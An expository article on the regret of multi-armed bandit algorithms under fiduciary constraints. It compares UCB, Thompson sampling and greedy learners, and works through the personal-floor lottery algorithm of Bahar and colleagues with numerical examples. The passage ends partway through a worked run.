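# The cost of exploration for a fiduciary: regret of constrained and unconstrained bandit learners

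## Regret and the cost of exploring without constraints

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options of unknown quality. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the original application was the design of ethical medical trials, which had to yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible. Websites now use the same mathematics to pick headlines, adverts, prices and recommendations.

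A fiduciary is a person or institution with a legal duty to act in a client's interest, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. This duty is in tension with how a bandit learner works. The learner finds the best option by trying options on people, and some of them do worse than they would have otherwise. A learner that explores less, or not at all, gives up some reward. Measuring how much requires comparing its loss with that of an unconstrained learner.

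### Arms, rounds and regret

The basic model has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, one person arrives, and the learner picks an arm for that person and observes a reward between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if not). Each arm has a fixed reward distribution, which the learner does not know at the start. Each reward is drawn independently from the chosen arm's distribution.

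The learner observes only the reward of the arm it picked, not how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. It has to try both arms because a learner that always picks arm 1 can never learn that arm 2 is better.

Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and μ* for the mean of the best arm. The gap of an arm is the difference, Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a). Regret is the reward lost over T rounds compared with always using the best arm:

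R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the arms the learner picked. The same number comes out if one multiplies each arm's gap by the number of people who got that arm and adds up the results.

Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 50%, so that B has a gap of 0.1. Giving A to all of 1,000 patients would yield 600 expected recoveries. If a learner gives B to 150 of them and A to the rest, the expected number is 585, so its regret is 15. The regret is the same even if those 150 happened to do well, because it is calculated from the arms' true means.

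A simple algorithm tries each arm a set number of times and then stays with the one that has the best average. Slivkins shows that even with a well-chosen number of trials, its regret is of order T^(2/3), because the number is fixed in advance and a plainly bad arm gets as many trials as one that is nearly the best. Better algorithms use the results so far to decide which arm to try next.

### UCB and Thompson sampling

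UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The standard version, UCB1, works like this:

1. Try each arm once.
2. For each arm, take its average reward so far and add a margin of √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried that arm.
3. Pick the arm with the largest sum, record the reward, and go back to step 2.

With probability very close to 1, every arm's true mean differs from its observed average by no more than the margin. The sum in step 2 is therefore the highest mean the arm could plausibly have.

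With T = 10,000, suppose A has averaged 0.60 over 400 trials and B has averaged 0.50 over 180. Adding their margins of 0.215 and 0.320 gives 0.815 for A and 0.820 for B, so UCB gives B to the next patient. A has the higher observed average, but B has had fewer trials, so its true average could be further above its observed one.

This optimism limits how often UCB picks a worse arm. If each arm's true mean is within its margin of the estimate, then the chosen arm's estimate plus margin is at least the best arm's, which is at least μ*. The chosen arm's gap therefore cannot exceed twice its margin. An arm's margin shrinks as it is tried more, so UCB can pick an arm with gap Δ at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times.

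Thompson sampling is much older (Thompson published it in 1933) and uses chance where UCB uses optimism. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, give the steps for rewards of 0 or 1:

1. For each arm keep a count of successes S and failures F, both zero at the start.
2. For each arm draw a random number from the Beta(S+1, F+1) distribution. This is a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1. It is flat when there are no data and narrows around the arm's observed rate as trials come in.
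3. Pick the arm with the highest draw, add the result to its count, and go back to step 2.

Thompson sampling picks each arm with a probability equal to the chance, given the data, that it is the best one. If one arm has six successes and four failures and another has one of each, the next person still gets the second arm about 38% of the time, despite its worse record. To handle rewards between 0 and 1, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes flipping a coin weighted by the reward and recording the outcome as a success or a failure.

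### What the two algorithms guarantee

UCB1 and Thompson sampling both have expected regret of at most order √(KT ln T), whatever the arms are like. Slivkins proves this for UCB1, and Agrawal and Goyal proved it for Thompson sampling. No algorithm can do better than order √(KT) on every problem, so any further improvement in the worst-case bound is at most logarithmic. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls UCB a no-regret algorithm because its average loss per round goes to zero, even though its total loss keeps growing.

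If the gaps stay fixed while T grows, the guarantee is far stronger, and regret grows only with log T. For UCB1 the explicit bound is

E[R(T)] ≤ 8 ln T · Σ 1/Δ(a) + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ(a)

with both sums over the arms that are worse than the best. Thompson sampling has a similar bound, and its leading constant is the best that any reasonable algorithm can achieve.

For the two treatments, this formula gives a bound of 1,106 lost recoveries among a million patients, compared with 100,000 if the learner gave everyone B. For 10,000 patients the bound is 737, compared with 1,000. For 1,000 patients it is 553, which is too weak to help because giving everyone B would lose only 100. Actual losses can be much lower than these bounds. But the guarantee is useful only for large T, and a small clinic could run for years without treating that many patients.

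The loss also comes early. If regret grew exactly logarithmically, the first thousand people out of a million would bear half of it. The real curve is flatter than a logarithm at the start, because no single round can add more than the largest gap. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) proved in *Explore First, Exploit Next* that regret first grows almost linearly, while the learner tries all the arms about equally often. The logarithmic phase begins only after a transition, which starts once differences between the arms become visible. Their result covers UCB, Thompson sampling and practically any other sensible method.

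Regret grows in a straight line for longer when the arms are harder to tell apart. If the best arm succeeds 5% of the time and another 4%, their theorem implies that for roughly the first 110 rounds the worse arm gets, on average, at least half of an equal share of the trials. They add that applications may often end before the logarithmic phase begins, especially with many arms.

Neither algorithm protects the people in those early rounds, because the UCB sum and the Beta draw depend on counts and rewards, not on what a person would have had without the learner. Regret is a total, so a loss of 0.1 for each of a hundred people counts the same as a loss of 1 for each of ten. In the UCB example, patient 581 gets the treatment with the worse record, and only later patients benefit from what the trial reveals. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this worry with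 a fictional website manager, who knows that standard bandit algorithms experiment "wildly" at first and is afraid to deploy one.

### When one trial settles the matter

Everything so far assumes noisy rewards, where one recovery is only weak evidence that an arm is good. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler model with static rewards, where a single trial reveals an arm's exact reward, which never changes. Rewards are whole numbers from 0 to some maximum H. Before any trial, both the learner and the people know how likely each value is for each arm.

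Without constraints, and with enough people, the best policy here is to try each of the K arms once and then keep using the best one. This loses at most K rounds' worth of reward, however large T is.

One example in the paper has three arms, with rewards equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, from 0 to 20 and from 0 to 10. Suppose the actual rewards are 8, 9 and 4. The first person gets 8, the second 9, the third 4, and everyone afterwards 9. Total regret is 1 + 0 + 5 = 6, however many people follow.

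When the third person arrives, the learner knows of an arm worth 9, and the untried arm is worth 5 on average. The untried arm beats 9 only if it is worth 10, which has a probability of 1/11. Trying it therefore lowers the third person's expected reward by 4 and raises each later person's by 1/11. Judged by total reward alone, the trial is worthwhile if more than 44 people follow. Bahar and colleagues call the near-certainty of poor arms for the first K people "a highly undesired property".

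With noisy rewards, the learner can never stop exploring entirely, because some doubt about every arm remains. It has to keep rechecking the arms, and the logarithmic term in the regret comes from these repeated checks.

### The default arm and the duties owed

A duty not to make people worse off compares the learner with the default arm, the option a person would use without the learner. The default arm's mean reward is μ0. In the model of Bahar and colleagues, it is the arm with the highest expected reward before any trial, since an uninformed person would choose that one. In Wu and colleagues' example, it is a company's existing website. Some duties also allow slack α, the share of the default's reward that the learner may lose. The company can afford to lose 10% of its revenue, so α = 0.1.

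Five duties are on offer:

- Under the strict duty, each person must get the arm that looks best on everything the learner knows.
- Under the personal floor, each person's expected reward, given all the learner knows and averaged over any lottery it uses to choose among arms, must be at least the default's.
- Under the total floor, the summed reward so far must at every moment be at least a fraction 1−α of what the default would have earned.
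- Under the per-round floor, the expected reward in each single round must be at least a fraction 1−α of the default's.
- Under consent, which economists call incentive compatibility, a person who knows only the prior (the odds before any trial), the algorithm and the recommendation must do best by following it.

A single decision can violate some of these standards and satisfy others. Suppose patient 581 receives B, where A is the default and the observed averages are the true means. This violates the strict duty, because A looks better. It also violates the personal floor, because B's mean of 0.50 is below A's 0.60, and the per-round floor with 10% slack, which requires 0.54. It still satisfies the total floor, because the 580 earlier patients produced 330 recoveries, about 95% of the 348 that A alone would have produced. Whether the patient would consent depends on what they believed about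 A and B beforehand, so it can't be determined from the treatment record alone.

### Three forms of price

A duty adds to a learner's regret, and the form of this extra regret, or price, matters more than its size at any one moment. In *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, Sellke and Slivkins (2020) write the regret of a constrained algorithm as a multiple of the regret of a near-optimal unconstrained one, plus a separate term. The price is additive if the multiple is 1 and the separate term does not grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. It is multiplicative if the multiple is above 1. It is linear if the extra regret is proportional to T, which happens when the duty permanently keeps the learner from the best arm.

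To see the difference, suppose the unconstrained regret is 3√T and add an invented price of each form.

| Price of the duty | Regret after 10,000 rounds | Regret after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3,000 |
| Additive, 500 in all | 800 | 3,500 |
| Multiplicative, a factor of 5 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Linear, 0.05 per round | 800 | 53,000 |

After 10,000 rounds, the additive and linear increases in regret are equal, and the multiplicative increase is the largest. After a million rounds, the linear increase is much larger than the others. An additive increase is preferable, and it is attainable in at least two settings. Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues for the total floor, achieves it, as does Thompson sampling with self-interested users once it has enough initial data.

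Sublinear regret means that regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round approaches zero. Regret must be measured against the best arm for this to guarantee that the learner ends up with that arm. Suppose the best arm has a mean reward of 0.7 and the default has 0.5, but a duty rules out every trial of the best arm, and the best permitted arm has a mean of 0.6. A learner that settles on the permitted arm has sublinear regret against that arm and beats the default by 0.1 per round, but it continues to lose 0.1 per round against the best arm indefinitely.

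Bahar and colleagues prove that their main algorithm is asymptotically optimal among learners that respect the personal floor, so their theorem doesn't show how much reward a learner loses by respecting it. Sellke and Slivkins do compare with unconstrained algorithms, but they use Bayesian regret, which averages over problems drawn from the prior. A worst-case bound implies the same bound on Bayesian regret, but the converse is false, because an algorithm that does well on average can still do badly on a particular problem.

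## The strict duty: always giving each person the best-known option

On the strictest view, a fiduciary owes each client its best current judgement and may not sacrifice one client's interests for the next client's. An adviser who thinks A is better than B must recommend A, even if recommending B might teach the adviser something that would help later clients.

### Loyalty and care

A fiduciary's two main legal duties are to act only for the client's benefit (loyalty) and to act with reasonable skill and diligence (care). The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, requires a trustee to run a trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries" and to use reasonable care, skill and caution. Courts judge care by what the trustee knew or could have found out at the time, so a sensible decision that turns out badly is not a breach.

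The duty of loyalty forbids sacrificing a client to a third party, even when the fiduciary gains nothing. This applies to a bandit learner that explores, because next year's patients are third parties to the patient being treated now. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, write that it can be "repugnant to harm an individual today" for the possible benefit of hypothetical people later. In one of their examples, doctors give a patient a drug they already think is inferior because the result will make their statistics more certain. Bahar and colleagues, who borrow the strict duty from law, write that it sometimes cannot be relaxed in fields such as banking and health care.

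The duty is also easy to check. A client who can see the records can work out which option looked best and compare it with the one they got. If a fiduciary may sometimes recommend a worse option in order to learn, the client will find it hard to tell whether the reason was exploration, carelessness or a kickback.

Still, the law does not clearly require such a strict reading. Under the same code, a trustee with several beneficiaries must treat them impartially, which can mean accepting less for one to benefit another. If a hospital's present and future patients resemble the beneficiaries of a single trust, some exploration might count as treating them impartially. The strict reading fits better where each client has a separate relationship with the fiduciary, as with a doctor or a financial adviser.

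### Why only a greedy learner complies

Bahar and colleagues call a learner a delegate if it acts as the client would with the same information. Formally, after any history of choices and rewards, the delegate's choice must have an expected reward at least as high as that of every lottery over the arms. A lottery can put all its weight on one arm, so the delegate must choose the arm with the highest expected reward and may randomise only between arms that tie. This is the greedy algorithm, which tries a new arm only when its expected reward is at least as high as that of every arm already tried.

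With static rewards, a greedy learner often stops learning almost at once. In the earlier example, three arms have rewards of up to 30, 20 and 10. The first person gets the first arm, which has the highest average reward, 15. In 20 cases out of 31 it yields more than 10, and the learner never tries another arm. If it yields 8, the second person gets the second arm, which averages 10. If that arm then yields 9, the learner never tries the third arm, which averages 5.

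If the third arm is worth 4, the strict learner's total regret is 1, compared with 6 for a learner that tries every arm. But if the third arm is worth 10, each person from the second onwards loses 1, however many people follow.

### An example with noisy results

Suppose a known treatment succeeds half the time. A new one succeeds 60% of the time, but the learner does not know this and starts with a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the new treatment's expected success rate is (S+1)/(S+F+2). This is at least 0.5 exactly when S is at least F. Suppose also that the learner breaks ties in favour of the new treatment. It then behaves as follows:

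1. The first patient gets the new treatment, because both treatments have an expected success rate of 0.5.
2. Each later patient also gets it, as long as successes at least equal failures.
3. Once failures exceed successes, the next patient gets the known treatment. Its results reveal nothing about the new one, so the learner's estimate of the new treatment never changes again and it never goes back.

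Let q be the probability that failures ever outnumber successes. The first patient fails with probability 0.4, which puts failures ahead immediately. Otherwise successes lead by one, and failures must first draw level and then go one ahead, which has probability q². So q = 0.4 + 0.6q². The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one applies because the successes' lead tends to grow over time. The learner therefore drops the better treatment permanently with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and in 40% of all runs it does so after the first patient.

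Every patient after that has a 0.1 lower chance of recovery, so the expected regret is about 0.067 per round forever. That is 666 lost recoveries over 10,000 patients and nearly 67,000 over a million. UCB1's expected loss over a million patients would be at most 1,106, and its regret grows logarithmically, as does Thompson sampling's. Yet the greedy learner never breaches the strict duty, because every patient gets a treatment that looks at least as good as the other at the time.

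If the new treatment is worse than the known one, the greedy learner does very well. When the new treatment's success rate p is below 0.5, the learner drops it after 1/(1−2p) patients on average, and each of those patients has a chance of recovery that is lower by 0.5−p. The expected total loss is therefore half a recovery, whatever p is.

Averaged over the uniform prior, the greedy learner's long-run loss is about 0.028 per round. A learner that always ended up with the better treatment would gain 0.125 per round over the known one, so the greedy learner keeps about 77% of the possible gain. This result depends on the two treatments being tied at the start. If the known treatment's success rate is one percentage point higher, at 51%, the learner never tries the new one because it looks worse from the start. The learner then gains nothing, and its average loss rises to 0.12 per round.

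People who did not know their place in a long queue would prefer a learner that explores. A defender of the strict duty can answer that the fiduciary's client is an actual person with a known place in the queue, and that the first patient gains nothing from the recovery of later patients.

### How general the failure is

The greedy learner in this example started with no data on the new treatment. Starting with data from a decent pilot study helps less than one would expect. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who read all earlier reviews and then choose the product that looks best. Together, these customers form a greedy learner. There are two arms with rewards of 0 or 1, and everyone starts with N₀ results from each.

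The proof combines two unlucky events. First, the better arm does poorly in the initial data, so its average falls below some threshold. Second, the worse arm's running average never drops below a slightly higher threshold. If both happen, nobody picks the better arm after the initial data, so its low average never changes.

This happens most obviously when all N₀ initial trials of the better arm fail, but the probability of that shrinks exponentially with N₀. Banihashem and colleagues show that the overall probability of this outcome is at least of order 1/√N₀ when the gap Δ between the arms is below roughly 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the pilot data therefore only halves this lower bound. Once N₀ is well above 1/Δ², the bound falls quickly. For a gap of 0.1, that takes more than about 100 results per arm. Regret still grows in proportion to T, but the rate may be tiny.

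Cautiously judging each arm by the bottom of its plausible range does not help the fiduciary, because the same lower bound on the risk of failure holds for any level of caution, given enough initial data. Mild optimism helps only somewhat, because if the fiduciary adds a margin of √(η/n) to an average based on n results, the probability of failure is still at least of order e^(−cη), for some constant c. To remove this risk, η has to grow with log T, as it does in UCB1.

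However, Banihashem and colleagues prove that regret becomes logarithmic again if just a small fixed share of people, chosen at random, use UCB1's level of optimism while the rest choose greedily. The linear regret therefore comes from allowing no exceptions. Their bound is inversely proportional to the share who explore, so it is about 100 times as large with 1% of people exploring as with everyone exploring.

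They also have a result for a learner whose prior is correct, meaning that the arms' means are drawn from it. Suppose arm 1's expected mean exceeds arm 2's by D before any trial. Then with probability at least D, a greedy learner never tries arm 2. To prove this, let Z be the expected amount by which arm 1's mean exceeds arm 2's, given everything seen so far. Z starts at D, and new evidence moves it up or down but leaves it unchanged on average. The learner tries arm 2 only once Z has fallen to zero or below. Since Z is at most 1, its average can stay at D only if arm 2 remains untried with probability at least D.

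This is often harmless because arm 2 is worse. But if the prior gives some weight to every combination of means, arm 2 is sometimes much better, so average regret grows linearly.

#### Clients who come back

The strict duty allows some exploration when the same client returns. A patient with a chronic illness may gain from trying a second drug this month if it might improve the next ten months. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines whether such self-interested trials produce enough exploration. In its model, each person makes a fixed number of choices in a row, plans them optimally for their own benefit, and leaves the results for the next person. Each trial slightly reduces that person's reward, and people may skip rounds.

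They found that learning still fails with positive probability on every problem of this kind, and that average regret is still linear. This holds whether people care about the sum of their rewards, the best one or the worst one. As the evidence against an arm builds up, trying it stops being worthwhile for anyone with only a few choices to make. There are exceptions outside the model. For example, if rewards are static and each person makes two choices and keeps the better result, the first person tries both arms and learns which is better.

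#### When one option's results reveal another's quality

Sometimes the learner knows how the arms' rewards are related. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that, when the list of possible reward patterns is finite, a greedy learner succeeds in such problems exactly when the true pattern has no "decoy". A decoy is another possible pattern with a different best arm, where that arm's mean reward is the same as in the true pattern. A learner that settles on this arm therefore sees no evidence of its mistake.

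In the example above, the true success rates are 0.5 and 0.6. A world with rates of 0.5 and 0.4 is a decoy, because in both worlds the known treatment succeeds half the time. If the learner knew that the two rates add up to 1.1, there would be no decoy, because a rate of 0.5 for one treatment would imply 0.6 for the other.

Greedy regret is logarithmic if the problem has no decoy. If it has one, then for some amount of starting data the learner has a positive probability of getting stuck for ever. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all problems in several standard families, including those where rewards are a linear function of an arm's features and those where similar arms have similar rewards. They add that when a greedy learner succeeds, it is because the problem is easy enough for almost any sensible algorithm to succeed.

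The theorem guarantees a probability of failure of at least order e^(−cK/Γ²), where Γ is the smallest difference between the decoy and any other possible pattern on an arm where they differ. With two arms and Γ = 0.1, K/Γ² is 200, so this lower bound is practically zero unless c is very small. The theorem therefore does not show that failure is likely, though the actual probability can be far higher than the bound, as the 2/3 in the example shows.

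Another exception occurs when there are very many arms. Slivkins and colleagues cite earlier work in which greedy learners have sublinear regret because a great many arms are nearly optimal. Dropping a good arm by mistake matters little if another is almost as good.

### The reply that varied clients make exploration free

So far we have assumed that all clients are alike. In practice, a doctor knows each patient's age, weight and history, and the best treatment may differ between patients. If drug A looks better for younger patients and drug B for older ones, the doctor collects results on both just by giving each patient the one that looks best for them.

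The standard model for this is the linear contextual bandit. A list of d numbers, called a context, describes each person. An arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights the learner does not know. The greedy learner estimates the weights from past results by least squares and gives each person the arm with the highest predicted reward.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that with two arms this learner has regret of order log T if people vary enough. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in that setting. Their condition, covariate diversity, says that for every vector u the smallest eigenvalue of

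E[X Xᵀ · 1{X·u ≥ 0}]

is at least some λ₀ > 0, where X is a random person's context and the last factor is 1 if X·u ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. In words, if one splits the population with any flat boundary through the origin, the people on each side still vary in every direction.

The greedy learner's current estimates define such a boundary, and the learner gives arm 1 to people on one side and arm 2 to people on the other. Each arm therefore goes to a varied group, however wrong the estimates are. In each round, each arm has at least a λ₀/x² chance of being chosen, where x is the maximum length of a context. The estimates improve steadily, so the expected loss in round t falls roughly as 1/t and the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as log T. The proof also assumes that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution and that not too many people lie close to the true boundary.

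The bound has large constants. With ten features that are each +1 or −1, noise of standard deviation 1 and weight vectors no longer than 1, the factor multiplying log T exceeds a million. The theorem describes how regret grows, but it can't usefully predict how much a particular clinic would lose.

Kannan and colleagues assume much less variety. In their model, an adversary chooses the contexts, and random noise with standard deviation σ is then added to each number. If all arms share the same weights, the greedy learner needs no starting data, and its regret is at most of order √(Td)/σ², up to logarithmic factors, so halving σ quadruples the bound. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) improved on earlier bounds and extended the approach to weights with a known structure.

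In medicine, however, each treatment usually has its own weights. Kannan and colleagues show that the learner then needs a "warm start", a set of initial results for every arm. The number required does not depend on T, but it grows as the noise gets smaller. With a large enough warm start, regret is at most of order √(TKd)/σ². If the warm start is too small, regret on some simple problems is linear in T with constant probability. The initial results could come from old records or from volunteers. If they come from clients who get an option that looks worse for them, the fiduciary has breached the strict duty before the guarantee applies.

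Covariate diversity also excludes some ordinary situations. Bastani and colleagues point out that it fails if the model has an intercept, a part of the reward that is the same for everyone. Kannan and colleagues note that it also requires every arm to be the best choice for a fair share of people, so no arm can be worse for everybody. The condition therefore fails when a new drug is somewhat better than the old one for everyone, which is the case above where the greedy learner went wrong two times out of three.

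Linearity matters as well as variety in contexts, because in a linear model, results from one group of people help predict results for very different people. Slivkins and colleagues show that the greedy algorithm fails on almost all problems, even with varied contexts, if the learner knows only that similar people respond similarly to similar arms.

The greedy learner does better in experiments than most of this theory suggests. Bastani and colleagues report a study by Bietti and others that compared contextual bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets from medicine, language and other fields. The greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of them. This is good evidence that natural variety can often substitute for exploration. But a dataset ends after a fixed number of rounds, and regret that grows linearly but slowly may not be noticeable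 by then. In simulations by Bastani and colleagues, the greedy algorithm beat standard ones when covariate diversity held and sometimes did badly when it did not.

A fiduciary usually can't know in advance whether its clients are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm tests for this as it runs. It starts out greedy and, after an initial period, checks in every round whether each arm's data vary enough in every direction. If the smallest eigenvalue for some arm falls below λ₀t/4, it switches permanently to an algorithm that explores. Greedy-First's regret is logarithmic even without covariate diversity and with more than two arms. With two arms and enough diversity, it very probably never switches.

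Under the strict duty, a fiduciary could run the test but not make the switch. Even after finding that it had stopped learning about an option, it would have to keep recommending the other one.

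## A guarantee for each person: how lotteries make exploration possible

The strict duty compares each recommendation with the best known arm, so each better arm the learner finds makes further exploration harder. The personal floor, which Bahar and colleagues propose as a compromise, compares each recommendation only with the default arm. Once the learner has found an arm better than the default, it can give some people a chance of receiving an untried arm. Even before it finds such an arm, it can put a promising untried arm and an unpromising one into the same lottery, so that the promising arm makes up for the unpromising one.

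### Two versions of the floor

Call the record of every arm tried so far, and what each one paid, the history h. For each new person the learner chooses a lottery, which gives arm r a probability p(r). The learner respects the personal floor if, for every person and every possible history,

Σ p(r) · E[X(r) | h] ≥ E[X(1) | h]

where X(r) is the reward of arm r and arm 1 is the default. With static rewards, the expected reward of an arm the learner has already tried is simply what it paid. For an untried arm it is the prior mean. Economists call this condition ex-ante individual rationality, "ex ante" because it applies before the draw.

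The strict personal floor, or ex-post individual rationality, applies the same test to each arm separately. Every arm with a positive probability in the lottery must have an expected reward of at least E[X(1) | h].

Both conditions use the learner's knowledge. The person's knowledge only determines which arm is the default. Suppose the default has a prior mean of 15, but the learner finds that its reward is 8. A newcomer who hasn't heard this still expects 15 but would actually get 8, so the floor is 8. If the reward turns out to be 25, the floor is 25, even though the newcomer would have accepted less.

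A short algorithm is enough for the strict personal floor. The learner tries the default, drops every arm whose prior mean is below the default's reward, tries each of the others once and keeps the best. This already allows more exploration than the strict duty does. For example, if the default yields 4 and a second arm yields 9, the learner may still try a third arm with a prior mean of 5 because 5 is more than 4, whereas the strict duty rules it out because 5 is less than 9.

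### What a lottery adds

Take again the three arms with rewards of 0 to 30, 0 to 20 and 0 to 10, whose prior means are 15, 10 and 5. Under either floor the first person must get the default. What the learner can do next depends on what the default pays:

- If it pays more than 10 (20 cases out of 31), no lottery over the other two arms reaches the floor, and everyone gets the default from then on.
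- If it pays 5 or less (6 cases), the learner can try both other arms in any order.
- If it pays between 6 and 10 (5 cases), the second arm meets the floor by itself and the third does not.

Lotteries are useful in the last of these situations. Suppose the default's reward is 8. A lottery that picks the third arm with probability q and the second arm with probability 1−q has a mean reward of 10(1−q) + 5q = 10 − 5q, which is at least 8 as long as q is no more than 0.4. The limit on q would be 0.8 if the default's reward were 6, and zero if it were 10.

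With q = 0.4, the search for something better than 8 can go two ways:

1. With probability 0.6, the draw picks the second arm, which pays more than 8 in 12 cases out of 21. If it pays 8 or less, the search is over, because the third arm's mean is only 5 and there is nothing left to balance it.
2. With probability 0.4, the draw picks the third arm, which pays more than 8 in 2 cases out of 11. If it doesn't, the next person gets the second arm for certain, and the learner has another 12 chances in 21.

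The total probability of success is 0.6 × 0.571 + 0.4 × (0.182 + 0.818 × 0.571), or about 0.60. Under the strict personal floor, the learner would have to try the second arm first with certainty, and the probability would be 0.57.

The order matters because the learner can try the second arm at any time, but it can try the third only while the second arm's high mean is still available to balance it. Trying the second arm alone wastes that high mean. The best order for learning would be to try the third arm first and then the second, which succeeds with probability 0.65, but the first person to explore would then have an expected reward of 5 instead of 8. The lottery gains part of the benefit of that order while keeping each person's expected reward at or above the guaranteed minimum.

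#### Whether the lottery is fair to the person who loses it

The floor holds before the draw but not after it. Once the draw picks the third arm, the person's expected reward is 5, and the learner has this information when it makes the recommendation. The abstract of the published paper by Bahar and colleagues describes a system that never recommends an action it knows to be worse, in expectation, than what the person would get alone. Read literally, this is the strict personal floor, which would rule out the third arm here. Their main algorithm fits the description only if "action" can mean the whole lottery.

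A fiduciary who relies on lotteries has to argue that a lottery should be judged when it is offered, before the draw, because a person who accepts it then gives up nothing in expectation. Once people know the result, they could reasonably ask for the default instead. The argument also requires an honest draw, since a learner that secretly redraws until the third arm comes up is giving people the third arm.

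Expected reward also leaves out risk. The default gives 8 for certain, while the lottery gives anything from 0 to 20. Someone who enters it has a 52% chance of getting less than 8 and a 42% chance of getting more. The second arm alone is also risky, since it would leave the person worse off 38% of the time, and even the strict personal floor permits that.

### Planning the search for a better arm

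The algorithm of Bahar and colleagues, Fiduciary Explore and Exploit (FEE), has three phases. It first searches for any arm that beats the default. If it finds one, it uses that arm to offset any expected loss from trying all the others. Finally, it gives everyone the best arm it has found.

The first phase is a planning problem, because a lottery that looks good now may leave the learner with no permitted lotteries later. Bahar and colleagues model it as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads, with known probabilities, to a new state. A state consists of the arms still untried, the default's reward and the best reward so far. In each state, the learner can choose any lottery over untried arms, provided the lottery's mean is at least the default's reward. The lotteries exclude arms already tried. Including one that paid less than the default would make the floor harder to meet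 and teach the learner nothing, and including the default would only slow exploration.

The search can end in two ways, each with its own score. If no permitted lottery remains, the score is the default's reward, since everyone will get that from then on. If the learner has found a better arm, the score is the expected maximum of that arm's reward and the rewards of all the untried arms, because in the second phase the learner will try every arm that could still be better. The best plan has the highest expected score. In the three-arm example, the lottery scores 11.77 and trying the second arm first scores 11.72. The difference is small because the third arm's reward can never exceed 10.

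#### Why two arms are enough

Most states have infinitely many permitted lotteries, but Bahar and colleagues prove that the learner needs to consider only those with one or two arms.

Suppose the default pays 12 and three untried arms have means of 15, 10 and 5. A lottery that gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a mean of exactly 12. The learner could get the same probabilities by first choosing between two smaller lotteries:

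- With probability 1/3, it uses a lottery with 0.4 on the first arm and 0.6 on the second.
- With probability 2/3, it uses a lottery with 0.7 on the first arm and 0.3 on the third.

Each of these also has a mean of 12, so each is permitted on its own. The expected score of the three-arm lottery is a weighted average of their expected scores, so at least one of them scores at least as high as the three-arm lottery. Their proof shows that every permitted lottery can be split this way, however many arms it has.

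The best odds for a pair are simple too. If the default paid R, and arm i has a mean above R and arm j a mean below it, the lottery gives arm j the probability

(μ(i) − R) / (μ(i) − μ(j))

which brings the lottery's mean down to exactly R. In the three-arm example this is (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4.

The learner can now find the best plan by working backwards from the states with the fewest untried arms. There are 2^K possible sets of untried arms and H + 1 possible rewards for the default, where H is the top reward. In each state the learner compares about K² pairs, summing at most H + 1 terms for each arm in a pair, so the total run time is O(2^K K² H²).

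With 10 arms and a top reward of 30, the computation takes about 92 million steps, which a laptop can do before the first person arrives. With 40 arms, it takes more than a billion billion steps. The algorithm suits a choice among a few treatments or routes, but an online shop could not use it for its whole catalogue.

### Using a better arm to pay for the rest

Once the learner has an arm that beats the default, the planning is over, and it can take the remaining arms in any order. Let B be the best reward so far, R the default's reward and μ the mean of the untried arm whose turn it is. FEE then does one of the following:

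1. If the untried arm cannot possibly pay more than B, it skips the arm.
2. If μ is at least R, it gives the arm to the next person for certain.
3. If μ is below R, it gives the next person the untried arm with probability (B − R)/(B − μ), and otherwise the best arm so far. It repeats this with new people until the draw picks the untried arm.

The formula comes from solving qμ + (1−q)B = R for q, so it gives the highest probability that the floor allows. Suppose the default gave a reward of 8 and the second arm gave 9. If the third arm has a mean of 5, its probability is (9 − 8)/(9 − 5) = 1/4. Each person in the lottery then has an expected reward of 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 9 = 8, and the lottery takes four people on average to produce a trial of the third arm. If the second arm had given 10 or more, the learner would not have tried the third.

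These people gain nothing, in expectation, from the discovery of an arm with a reward of 9. Under the strict duty, they would get that arm straight away. FEE instead uses the whole surplus to explore until every arm worth trying has been tried, and only then passes on the benefit.

This phase cannot last long. Rewards are whole numbers, so B is at least 1 more than R. The difference between B and μ is at most H, so the probability of a trial is at least 1/H. On average, each arm therefore takes at most H people, and all the arms together take at most KH. The first phase adds at most K people, since each of them tries a new arm.

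#### A complete run

Bahar and colleagues give an example with four arms, whose rewards are uniformly distributed from 0 to 40, 30, 20 and 10 respectively, so the prior means are 20, 15, 10 and 5. The actual rewards, which the learner does not know, are 6, 3, 7 and 2.

1. The first person gets the default, which pays 6.
2. The best plan pairs the second arm with the fourth. By the formula for pairs, the fourth arm gets a probability of 0.9. Suppose the draw picks the second arm anyway, and it pays 3.
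3. The plan now pairs the third arm with the fourth, which gets a probability of 0.8. Suppose the draw picks the third arm. It pays 7, so the learner has found something better than the default.
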